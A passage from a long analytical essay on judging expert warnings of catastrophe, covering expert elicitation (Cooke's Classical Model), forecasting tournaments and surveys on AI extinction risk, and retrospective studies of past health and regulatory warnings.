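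The number of Nobel laureates is more informative than either total, because it comes with a denominator. About half of all living laureates signed in 1992, so support among them was not limited to a few eccentrics. But a Nobel prize in physics doesn't qualify anyone to judge fish stocks, and the figure doesn't distinguish laureates who refused from those who never replied. The 15,364 signers of 2017 have no comparable denominator. They were well under 1% of the world's several million scientists, but most of the others had probably never seen the article.

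Nearly ten times as many people signed in 2017 as in 1992. If the correlation among signers was 0.3 both times, the increase added less than 0.01 to the effective number of opinions. The correlation may well have been higher, since the 2017 signers all endorsed one short article by eight authors. Some signers surely checked the parts they knew about, and a marine biologist who confirmed the figures on dead zones would have added some evidence, but readers can't tell from the list which signers checked anything.

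### What to ask the organisers for

Ten pages of reasons, each written by an expert who hasn't seen the others, would probably be more useful than a thousand signatures. A reader could then see whether the experts have ten arguments or one, and whether they all rely on the same article. As Dellsén argues elsewhere, a consensus also carries more weight when the same experts disagree on related theories, because this makes it less likely that they just follow each other.

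If the experts are going to meet, the organisers should record each person's estimate before the discussion starts, so that the original views aren't lost. *Independent versus Collective Expertise* (Catonini, Kurbatov and Stepanov, 2019) models experts who care about their reputations and may follow the herd. In the model, letting experts share information before they give advice improves the advice when initial uncertainty is low and makes it worse when initial uncertainty is high, as it usually is for new hazards.

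Organisers could also send the statement to every member of a professional society and publish how many signed, refused or didn't answer, along with any reasons members gave. Better still, they could offer several specific statements and let people sign only the ones they accept. In the example of the 300 experts, a listener would then find 100 names under the statement about accidents, and could ask the other 200 why they hadn't signed it.

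## Asking experts for numbers instead of statements

Organisers can ask each expert for a probability or a range instead of gathering signatures. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for collecting and combining these figures. It reveals disagreements that a joint statement hides. But even someone who knows nothing about the subject can give a number, so a listener also needs a way to tell whose numbers deserve weight.

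### Cooke's test questions

In the best-known method, the Classical Model, analysts test the experts before relying on them. The mathematician Roger Cooke set out the method in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*, and analysts have applied it to nuclear accidents, volcanic eruptions and melting ice sheets.

The analyst starts by writing ten or more test questions from the experts' own field. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure. They think the true value has a 5% chance of being below the low figure, a 5% chance of being above the high figure, and an equal chance of being above or below the middle one. For example, an expert might estimate that an eruption threw out 2 million, 9 million and 30 million tonnes of ash.

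The three figures divide the possible answers into four bands. If the expert is well calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities match how often things happen, about 5% of the true values will fall in the bottom band, 45% in each of the middle bands and 5% in the top one. Over 20 questions, that would be 1, 9, 9 and 1. The calibration score measures how far the expert's results depart from this pattern:

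gap = sum over the four bands of s × ln(s / p)

calibration score = chance that a well-calibrated expert would have a gap at least this large

Here s is the share of true values that fell in a band, and p is the share that should have. To find the chance, the analyst multiplies the gap by twice the number of questions and looks up the result in a standard table of the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. If the score is below 0.05, bad luck is a poor explanation for the expert's misses.

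An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score. The analyst takes an interval wide enough to hold every expert's figures and the true value, and works out how much more the expert has committed to than someone who finds every value in it equally likely:

information score = sum over the four bands of p × ln(p / w)

In this formula, w is the band's share of the whole interval, so narrow middle bands raise the score. The analyst averages this score over the questions and multiplies the average by the calibration score. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product, except that experts whose calibration falls below a chosen minimum get no weight.

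Suppose three experts answer 20 test questions, and each always gives ranges of the same width:

| Expert | True values in the four bands | Share of the interval inside the 5%–95% range | Calibration score | Information score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2, 8, 9, 1 | 60% | 0.83 | 0.23 | 22% |
| Precise | 2, 8, 9, 1 | 30% | 0.83 | 0.79 | 78% |
| Overconfident | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10% | 0.0001 | 1.76 | 0.03% |

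Half of the true values fell outside the overconfident expert's ranges, when only a tenth should have. That expert has the highest information score, but the score doesn't make up for such poor calibration. The precise expert gets more weight than the cautious one because they are equally well calibrated and the precise expert's ranges are half as wide.

### Do the weights help?

The simplest alternative is to give every expert the same weight. Abigail Colson and Roger Cooke compared the two approaches in 2017, using 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. Performance weights did better in 32 of them, but they were scored on the same test questions used to set the weights. When Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of the questions and scored the results on the rest, performance weights did better in 26 of the 33, which would happen by chance only about once in a thousand times.

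That comparison scored each method on calibration multiplied by information, which is also what performance weights are designed to maximise. Performance weights reached only about 75% of the calibration score of equal weights but were twice as informative. Someone deciding how high to build a sea wall might reasonably prefer the wider, safer ranges that equal weights produce.

In 2008, the decision analyst Robert Clemen found less support for the method. Using data from 14 earlier studies, he left out one test question at a time and predicted its answer with weights based on the other questions. Performance weights had no reliable advantage. Cooke objected that this procedure is biased against them, because leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight just when the analyst is predicting that question. The later results favour Cooke, though less strongly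 than the 32 out of 33 suggests. The method can also leave a decision largely to one person, such as the precise expert in the table.

A bigger problem for warnings of catastrophe is finding suitable test questions. A volcanologist who gives good ranges for past eruptions will probably give good ranges for the next one. But nobody can write test questions about human extinctions, so an analyst has to ask about smaller or nearer events and assume that experts who estimate those well will also estimate extinction risk well.

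### Tetlock's political experts

Experts often do badly even on questions that can be checked within a few years. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock collected about 82,000 forecasts over two decades from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. These experts were hardly more accurate than someone who gave every outcome the same probability, and less accurate than simple formulas that extended recent trends. About 15% of the events they called impossible happened, and about 25% of those they called certain didn't. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worst, especially when they forecast far ahead in their own speciality.

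These results are a reason to distrust confident reassurance as much as confident alarm, but they don't show that generalists predict better than experts. The review *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* found surprisingly few studies that compare the two. In the best of them, skilled forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. The reviewers also reject the popular claim that superforecasters, the most accurate people in Tetlock's later tournaments, beat US intelligence analysts by 30%.

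### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Tetlock and his colleagues later asked superforecasters and experts about catastrophes, in a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the tournament. It had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, and most of the experts specialised in AI, nuclear war, biological threats or climate change. Participants first made their own forecasts, then discussed them in teams and tried to change each other's minds.

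The organisers defined a catastrophe as more than 10% of humanity dying within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. The table gives the median answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and from a post by Hadshar and the institute. The experts in the AI rows are the 30 or so who specialised in AI.

| Event | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
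|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 1% | 6% |
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The nuclear and biological experts put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 2%, and 15 general existential-risk specialists put it at 4.75%. The superforecasters and experts were furthest apart on AI in percentage points, but in relative terms they disagreed almost as much about extinction from nuclear war, which the superforecasters put at 0.074% and the nuclear experts at 0.55%.

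Forecasters can't be rewarded after an extinction for having predicted it, so for questions about the distant future the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what the other participants will say. The people who did this best gave lower estimates of risk. Among the AI experts, the five best scorers gave a median estimate of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all the AI experts.

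That would be a reason to prefer the lower figures if people who predict opinions well also predict distant events well, but there is little evidence on this. The superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting each other, while both groups predicted the experts about equally well. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters may simply know each other's views, since they are a small community that has spent a lot of time discussing forecasts.

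Differing views about how soon AI will become powerful explain only part of the disagreement. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Even on this assumption, the experts' median was six times the superforecasters'.

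Four months of discussion and prizes for persuasive arguments changed few minds. Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they don't expect to be proved wrong soon. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. The Forecasting Research Institute later ran a project with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

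The experts also may not have represented their fields well. About 42% of them had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, as saying that he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only some of the participants.

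### The first results, in 2025

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate of these groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse.

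Both groups had underestimated AI. For four questions about it, the table gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what then happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
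| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts had given these results about two and a half times as much probability. If the four questions were independent, a listener could multiply the probabilities and conclude that the results favoured the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four mostly depended on how fast AI was improving, so the evidence is probably closer to that from a single result, about 2.5 to 1.

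Both groups expected climate technology to improve faster than it did, but the superforecasters were closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50, and the experts' was $3.50.

Neither group's members did better on average than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. This resembles Tetlock's earlier results, though many of the questions were about rare events or slow trends, which suit such rules. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's, but it still wasn't clearly more accurate than extending the trend.

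The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether the more accurate participants gave different estimates of long-run risk. The correlations between short-run accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, so there was little reason to expect Cooke's method of weighting participants by their accuracy on the short-run questions to raise or lower the estimate of extinction risk. For now, nobody can use the participants' short-run records to decide whose estimate of extinction risk to believe. More results may change this, since there were only 38 questions and few of them were about disasters.

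### What AI researchers say in surveys

A tournament takes months of the participants' time, so most figures for expert opinion come from surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The survey ran in October 2023, and about 15% of those invited responded.

The organisers asked each participant one of three questions about extinction to see how much wording mattered. The median answer was 5% among the 1,321 researchers asked for the chance that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". It was also 5% among the 655 who were asked the same question with a limit of 100 years. The median was 10% among the 661 asked for the chance that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause this outcome.

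Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the 10% should have been no higher than the first 5%. Different people answered each question, so no individual contradicted themselves. But naming a cause apparently made the outcome seem more likely, just as people find detailed stories of disaster more convincing than a general claim. The round medians also suggest that many researchers were choosing between a few familiar numbers.

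Wording had even larger effects on forecasts of when AI would outperform people. When the researchers named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, their answers implied a wait of 17 years, compared with 34 years when they gave probabilities for fixed years. The combined forecast was 2047, but it was 2116 for machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply, which is nearly the same thing.

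Members of the public can be even more sensitive to wording. The tournament's organisers asked a separate sample for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when people answered in percentages, but about 1 in 30 million when they answered in odds after seeing examples of very unlikely events. The Forecasting Research Institute didn't test this on its experts. An employee who replied to comments on the announcement expected a smaller effect in experts, because most already had views on the subject. That is plausible, but the public's medians differed more than a millionfold, so even a much smaller effect in experts could matter.

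### Why 5% and 3% can both be true

A survey from University College London seems to contradict these results. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024, with a response rate of 7.6%. They asked researchers what one thing about AI worried them most, and sorted the 3,718 written answers into categories. Only 3.4% named existential risk, while 10.6% named malicious use, 9.9% misuse, 8.8% misinformation and 7.1% jobs.

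The 5% is a probability and the 3.4% is a share of people. If every researcher thought AI had a 5% chance of causing extinction and a 95% chance of spreading misinformation, they might all name misinformation as their greatest worry. People also worry more about harms that are close or already happening. The 3.4% would be the same whether the other researchers thought extinction impossible or gave it a 10% chance, so it doesn't measure how likely they think extinction is.

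The two surveys agree more closely where their questions are similar. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern various problems deserved, misinformation came first, with 86% of researchers calling it a substantial or extreme concern. Researchers in both surveys were also broadly optimistic. In the 2023 survey, 68% thought good outcomes from highly advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, and in the later survey, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

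The 3.4% figure also depends on how the researchers sorted the answers. They put "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified worries about safety (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) in separate categories. One answer could count in up to three categories, so the five categories together cover at most 12% of the answers, which is still a small minority.

O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the 2023 survey for treating researchers as if their expertise let them predict the future, and point out that its organisers focus on existential risk. Grace and colleagues themselves say that the researchers are experts in AI, not forecasting. But asking people only for their greatest worry would not solve this, because a policymaker may need to know about a danger that many people take seriously but few rank first.

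### Who answers, and what counts as a catastrophe

Estimates are much higher among people who work on AI risk. In a survey published in February 2026, 59 leaders in AI safety gave a median of 25% for human extinction by 2100. They have thought about the subject more than most, but people who consider the risk negligible seldom choose to work on it. The survey is therefore good evidence of this community's beliefs but not of a typical AI researcher's.

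An audience can be an even more selective sample. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed people at a Harvard talk about Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The 89 people who completed both surveys estimated the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment if AI development went largely unimpeded. Their median answer was in the 40–60% range before the talk and the 60–80% range afterwards. Nine of the 15 who had known little about the subject raised their estimates. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs.

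How the event is defined can matter as much as who is asked. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. The panel gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030 if organisations continued their current practices. For dangerous AI capabilities, the most severe type, the figure was 21.5%.

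These figures are far higher than the 0.35% that AI experts in the tournament gave to an AI catastrophe by 2030, but the two groups may not disagree by nearly that much. The tournament defined a catastrophe as roughly 800 million deaths. In the Delphi study, a million deaths would count, and so would $100 billion in financial losses, which is less than the damage from Hurricane Katrina. The Delphi panel also answered three years later, after a lot of progress in AI.

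The 18 figures are also difficult to combine. If the risks were unrelated, a 10% chance of each would imply an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe within five years. But the risks overlap, since an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under several headings, so the combined chance must be lower. Saeri and colleagues caution that their figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

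### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments shouldn't rely on any of these estimates of extinction risk. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for extinction from AI.

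One way to estimate a probability is to count similar past cases, as car insurers do. Narayanan and Kapoor think that nothing in the past is similar enough to people losing control of a superintelligent machine. We can learn very little about that risk from the extinction of animal species or the industrial revolution.

Experts can also calculate a risk from a theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to work out how often large ones should occur. Nobody has a comparable model of how AI and its regulation will develop.

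That leaves personal judgment, which a forecaster can support only with a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor show that such a record is weak evidence of accuracy on rare events. If one forecaster knows the true probability of everything, and a second knows it too but never gives a figure below 1%, the second might overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Yet each time the event doesn't happen, saying 1% adds only 0.0001 to the second forecaster's Brier score (the squared error). It would take about a trillion forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster is better.

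This is a strong argument against using track records to choose between very small probabilities, but it is weaker for large ones. Someone who gave a 25% chance to every rare disaster would add 0.0625 to their score each time nothing happened, and the error would soon become obvious. But when someone gives a 25% chance of extinction, nobody knows whether they make the same mistake about more ordinary events.

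Narayanan and Kapoor also think the estimates are probably too high, because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and because some scoring rules set an unlimited penalty for giving 0% to something that happens. They deliberately leave out reasons why the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict people's freedom. That may be a fair principle for making laws, but a listener who only wants to know how large the risk is has to consider errors in both directions.

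Narayanan and Kapoor also say that if anyone's figures deserve trust, the forecasters' do, rather than the AI experts'. The 2025 results don't support this, because the two groups were equally accurate overall and the experts did better on AI. These results don't show that the experts are right about extinction, but they remove one reason for preferring the forecasters' lower figure.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader who commented on the essay objected that if nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident about this. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. The reader agreed, but asked that the policies also help if the risk is high.

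Governments can't entirely avoid probabilities by refusing to state them. Suppose a safety rule would cost $1 billion and might prevent a disaster that would cost $100 trillion. A government that rejects the rule purely because of its cost is acting as if the rule would lower the chance of disaster by less than 1 in 100,000. Stating that number lets other people challenge it, though it doesn't make the number more accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor object to arguments like this because, if a disaster is bad enough, even a made-up probability can justify almost any measure. That danger is real, and it is a good reason to ask how someone arrived at a probability before multiplying it by the size of the disaster.

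### Better questions than "how likely is doom?"

A single probability of extinction depends on both the danger and what people will do about it. Another reader of the essay gave the example of an asteroid on course for Earth. If everyone expects engineers to deflect it, the chance of extinction is close to zero, but canceling the mission for that reason would be absurd. A government needs to know how much the probability would change if it acted.

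Saeri and colleagues asked their panel for both figures. With practical safety measures in place, the number of risks that the panel gave more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm fell from 18 to five. The panel may be wrong about both situations, but the comparison is at least some evidence of what the measures might achieve.

Experts can also say how firmly they hold an estimate. Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser distinguish three things that people confuse when they talk about confidence: how good the evidence is, how much reasonable people's opinions vary, and how much new information could change the estimate. Two experts may both say 3%, one after years of measurements and the other after a few minutes' thought. A government might act at once on the first estimate but pay for more research before acting on the second.

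Asking about nearer events also helps. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts of AI's progress and economic effects can be useful, because many of them will soon turn out right or wrong. They prefer questions about real work to questions about exam scores, which may be poor evidence of whether AI can replace anyone. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock similarly wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), before their tournament began, that ordinary tournaments suit existential risk badly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly.

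### What a number adds to a warning

A listener can learn from a number how likely an expert thinks a catastrophe is, but often can't learn this from a call for action. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at only 0.38%. Yet Hadshar and the institute report that superforecasters and experts alike would give AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 to be divided between different risks. A person who thinks the risk is 0.38% and another who thinks it is 25% could both sign a statement that it deserves more attention.

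With numbers, readers can also compare one person's estimates for different risks. In the tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high ones for nuclear war and biological threats, so part of any estimate reflects the person's general level of worry. Comparing an expert's estimate for AI with their estimate for nuclear war removes some of this effect. An expert who gives 3% to both has said less about AI in particular than one who gives 3% to AI and 0.01% to nuclear war.

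But numbers can make experts seem to know more than they do. The 2.13% figure for an AI catastrophe is the median of 88 people's guesses, not a measurement. Half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 lay between 0.25% and 12%. Grace and colleagues quote a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10% for the experts' median. This describes how much the median might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how far it might be from the truth. Quadrupling the number of experts would roughly halve the interval's width even if none of them knew anything about extinction.

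Such figures can still give readers good reason to change their minds. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had put the risk of extinction from AI at 33%. He found some of the participants' arguments weak, but lowered his estimate to between 20% and 25% because so many careful people had given much lower ones. A bare statement that AI might be dangerous could hardly have changed his estimate, since he already believed it.

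The next large set of tournament questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the experts will again have been closer on the speed of AI progress, but the two groups' different estimates of what would happen after AGI arrives will still be untested.

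## Finding out how often past warnings were right

Nobody will know for decades whether the long-range forecasts about AI were any good, but older warnings about other technologies have had time to prove true or false. In *True Warnings and False Alarms*, Mazur (2010) examined 31 health warnings in the news between 1948 and 1971, looking for early signs people could have used to decide which ones to believe. He judged 18 of them (58%) true and 13 false, according to a review of the book in the magazine *Resources*.

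### How Mazur chose and judged the cases

Allan Mazur, a sociologist and engineer, took his cases from a 1977 book by Edward Lawless, *Technology and Social Shock*. Lawless's team had listed more than 200 episodes since the Second World War in which news about technology alarmed part of the public, and studied 45 of them in detail. The team meant the 45 to be representative but followed no strict criteria, and left out routine dangers such as transport accidents, factory fires and mine disasters. Mazur dropped the cases that didn't involve a serious threat to health, such as a maize disease and a dispute over whether an antique statue was genuine. The remaining 31 include birth control pills, thalidomide, fluoride in drinking water, mercury in tuna and injuries on artificial turf.

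To judge whether the warnings were true, Mazur generally accepted the current view of bodies such as the US National Academy of Sciences, even when some scientists dissented. He thought anyone who searched long enough could find an expert to defend almost any of the 31 warnings. Where the evidence was still inconclusive, he relied on what regulators do. Nobody knows whether very low doses of X-rays are harmful, but regulators agree that people should avoid needless exposure, so he counted the early warnings about X-rays as true. This standard is generous to the warnings, since regulators may be acting only as a precaution.

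Mazur tested four features of warnings. He expected true warnings to come more often from reputable scientists. He expected false alarms to more often come from people who already disliked the producer, get exaggerated publicity, and arise from an issue that was already popular.

Mazur defined the source of a warning as whoever gave the information to the first journalist to report it. He classed a source as reputable science if it consisted of professional researchers at a recognised institution who had reported their work in a recognised publication. Such scientists warned about fluoroscopes, the X-ray machines that shoe shops used to measure customers' feet, because they knew that high doses of radiation cause cancer. The warnings about fluoride came instead from political activists in Wisconsin who objected to "rat poison" in the water.

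The best clue to whether a warning was true was its source. Warnings from scientists were true more than twice as often as warnings from government officials or citizens' groups. Warnings were also more likely to be true if they appeared on their own than if the news was already full of other health scares. Warnings that sources or journalists had made unusual efforts to get into the news were as likely to be true as others, so it is a mistake to dismiss a warning because newspapers cover it heavily.

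*Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book about pesticides, was right that DDT harmed wildlife, even though two clues counted against her. She wrote as a journalist and citizen rather than as a researcher at a scientific institution, and her readers remembered recent alarms about contaminated cranberries (false) and thalidomide (true).

The result about sources is also partly circular. Mazur used established scientific bodies to decide which warnings were true, and then found that warnings from established scientists were true more often. If the scientific establishment was wrong about a hazard in 1965 and still is, Mazur would count the scientists as right. This probably explains a few cases at most, because we can tell whether thalidomide or shoe-shop fluoroscopes were dangerous without relying on the National Academy's judgment.

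### Turning a feature into a likelihood ratio

With counts of true and false warnings from each kind of source, a listener could work out how much the source matters. The totals in this table are Mazur's, but the other numbers are invented to fit them and the finding that scientists were right more than twice as often:

| First source of the warning | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
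| Scientists (invented) | 13 | 3 | 81% |
| Officials and citizens' groups (invented) | 5 | 10 | 33% |
| All 31 warnings | 18 | 13 | 58% |

On these numbers, scientists were the source of 13 of the 18 true warnings (72%) and 3 of the 13 false ones (23%). The likelihood ratio for a scientific source is therefore 72 divided by 23, or about 3.1. Before knowing the source, a listener would give a warning of this kind odds of 18 to 13 of being true. Multiplying those odds by 3.1 gives about 13 to 3, as in the first row.

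There are so few cases that changing one verdict noticeably changes the ratio. If Mazur had counted one of the scientists' 13 true warnings as false, perhaps one about X-rays, the ratio would have fallen to about 2.5.

If scientists' warnings were true more than twice as often as the others, the odds that a warning was true must also have been more than twice as high when it came from scientists. This follows from the published finding without any invented numbers. Whether a warning came from scientists is therefore useful evidence, and a newspaper reader can often find it out in a minute.

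The four features don't include how specific a warning was, so the study can't show whether specific warnings were right more often than general ones. Nearly all of the 31 cases concern a particular substance, device or place, such as plutonium at Rocky Flats in Colorado or a nuclear test on Amchitka Island in Alaska, and none resembles a warning that chemistry might end civilisation. The 58% is therefore a poor guide to how often such broad warnings come true.

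### Hansen and Tickner's search for false alarms

Governments that act on warnings may regulate things that are safe. In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a collection of cases in which people had ignored early warnings of real hazards. While preparing it, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of the opposite mistake but received no suitable ones. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the second volume, Hansen and Tickner found 88 cases that someone had described as a false alarm or needless regulation, and compared each with the findings of scientific panels.

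They used a definition from *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner. A case counts as a mistaken regulation only if the authorities acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence gives at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk wasn't there. Four of the 88 cases met both conditions: the American swine flu vaccinations of 1976, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, official reluctance to allow the irradiation of food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned.

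About a third of the cases were real risks. One was acid rain, which critics had said posed little or no threat to American forests, lakes, crops or health. A US government programme reported in 1996 that most forests were not known to have suffered, but that acid rain had damaged some very sensitive ones, especially high-altitude spruce and fir in the east. Hansen and Tickner reasonably call this a real risk. But a warning that acid rain was killing most of America's forests would have been wrong and still wouldn't count as a false alarm.

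Another third were undecided, including the claim that mobile phones cause brain cancer. Even a confidence of 67% can be hard to reach, because scientists seldom declare anything harmless. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as "probably not carcinogenic to humans".

Some of the remaining cases failed the definition because no government had acted. In 1998 a small study suggested that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine might be linked to autism. Large studies found no link, and ten authors of the 1998 study withdrew their support for its findings. Hansen and Tickner list the case as an unregulated alarm because health authorities kept recommending the vaccine. Most people would still call it a false alarm, and a harmful one, since fewer British parents had their children vaccinated.

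In other cases, critics had considered only one danger, for example accidents at nuclear power stations but not the waste. In still others, removing one risk would have created another. Nitrites in cured meat can form carcinogens in the body, but they also prevent botulism. American regulators allowed them but required bacon makers to use less and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which helps keep the carcinogens from forming.

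The number of false alarms depends heavily on the definition. Taking "about a third" as 29 cases, these are the limits:

| What counts as a false alarm | Cases out of 88 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A government acted, and there is high confidence that the risk was absent | 4 | 5% |
| Also every unregulated alarm, every case where critics considered only one danger, and every trade-off between risks | at most about 30 | 34% |
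| Also every undecided case, if all of them turn out to be harmless | at most about 59 | 67% |

The true figure is surely below 67%, since nuclear waste and nitrites pose some risk and a few of the undecided hazards will probably turn out to be real. But a reader who hears that only four of 88 alleged false alarms were in fact false could easily conclude that the other 84 warnings were right, when only about 29 were.

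The 88 cases are ones that somebody had complained about, mostly authors who thought governments regulate too much, so these percentages don't measure the share of all warnings that are false. The review tests the complaints, and it shows that many of the best-known examples of needless regulation are poor ones. Hansen and Tickner also conclude that mistaken regulations are rare compared with ignored hazards. But they compare the four cases that met their definition with ignored hazards that editors had picked as instructive, and neither group is a representative sample.

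The review is also not independent of Mazur's work, which is one of four sources that supplied most of the 88 cases. Both studies include fluoride, and one of Hansen and Tickner's four mistaken regulations concerned a maize disease that Mazur dropped because it didn't threaten health.

### Clarke and Eddy's checklist

Richard Clarke, once the chief counter-terrorism adviser on the US National Security Council, and R. P. Eddy, who also worked there, wanted to be able to tell before a disaster which experts were right. In their book *Warnings*, they call these experts Cassandras, after the Trojan princess whose true prophecies nobody believed. Clarke and Eddy looked for what was common to catastrophes that an expert had foreseen and the authorities had failed to prevent, including Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident, the rise of Islamic State and Bernard Madoff's investment fraud.

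The result is a list of 24 factors that they call the Cassandra Coefficient. Clarke explained to Big Think that the factors fall under four headings:

- **The expert:** for example, whether they have proven technical skill, rely on data, or put people off with their personality.
- **The warning:** for example, whether nothing like the predicted event has ever happened before.
- **The decision makers:** for example, whether they understand the evidence, have too much else to deal with, or each assume that someone else is responsible.
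- **The critics:** for example, whether they have a personal or professional stake in the warning being wrong.

Despite its name, the coefficient comes from judgment rather than calculation. Analysts are supposed to weigh the factors themselves, as Garber (2017) explains in *Warnings*, a review with the same title as the book.

Clarke and Eddy want the list to pick out people who are both right and likely to be ignored, but these are separate questions. A busy minister who doesn't understand the evidence will ignore a false warning as readily as a true one, so the minister's confusion is very weak evidence about whether the warning is true. The factors about the expert are more relevant. At an event covered by MIT News, Clarke said that the person must be a recognised expert in the field and have studied the data, which fits Mazur's finding about scientists.

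The more serious objection is that Clarke and Eddy built the list from cases in which the expert was right. Suppose that all of their vindicated experts relied on data. If 90 out of 100 experts whose warnings came to nothing also did, the likelihood ratio for relying on data is only 100 divided by 90, or about 1.1. If just 10 of the 100 did, the ratio is 10. Nobody can tell which is the case by studying only the experts who were right. Clarke and Eddy acknowledge that there are always many predictions of doom and that most deserve to be ignored, but they didn't use those predictions to make the list.

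Bayesian Investor's *Book review*, by a blogger who picks shares for a living, makes much the same complaint. Clarke and Eddy praise an analyst who foresaw the near-collapse of the bank Citigroup in 2008. The reviewer replies that thousands of similarly competent people warn about various companies, and that he ignores most of them because the warnings that come true look too much like the ones that don't. He also tried the checklist on the Madoff case. He scored the expert high and the decision makers moderate, but the warning and its critics low, so he would have given the case fairly low priority. Clarke and Eddy would probably have scored it differently, but if a careful reader can use the checklist and still miss one of the disasters it was based on, the result depends heavily on who uses it.

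A fair test would be to have people apply the checklist to a mix of true and false old warnings, without knowing how any of them turned out, and see whether the true ones score higher. Mazur's 31 cases would work if the people were too young to remember them.

It can also be hard to say whether a warning came true. Clarke writes that before the attacks of 11 September 2001, he and others had established that al-Qaeda intended to strike, but not when, where or how. Someone compiling a record of warnings could count that as a full or a partial success.

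### What is missing from every record of warnings

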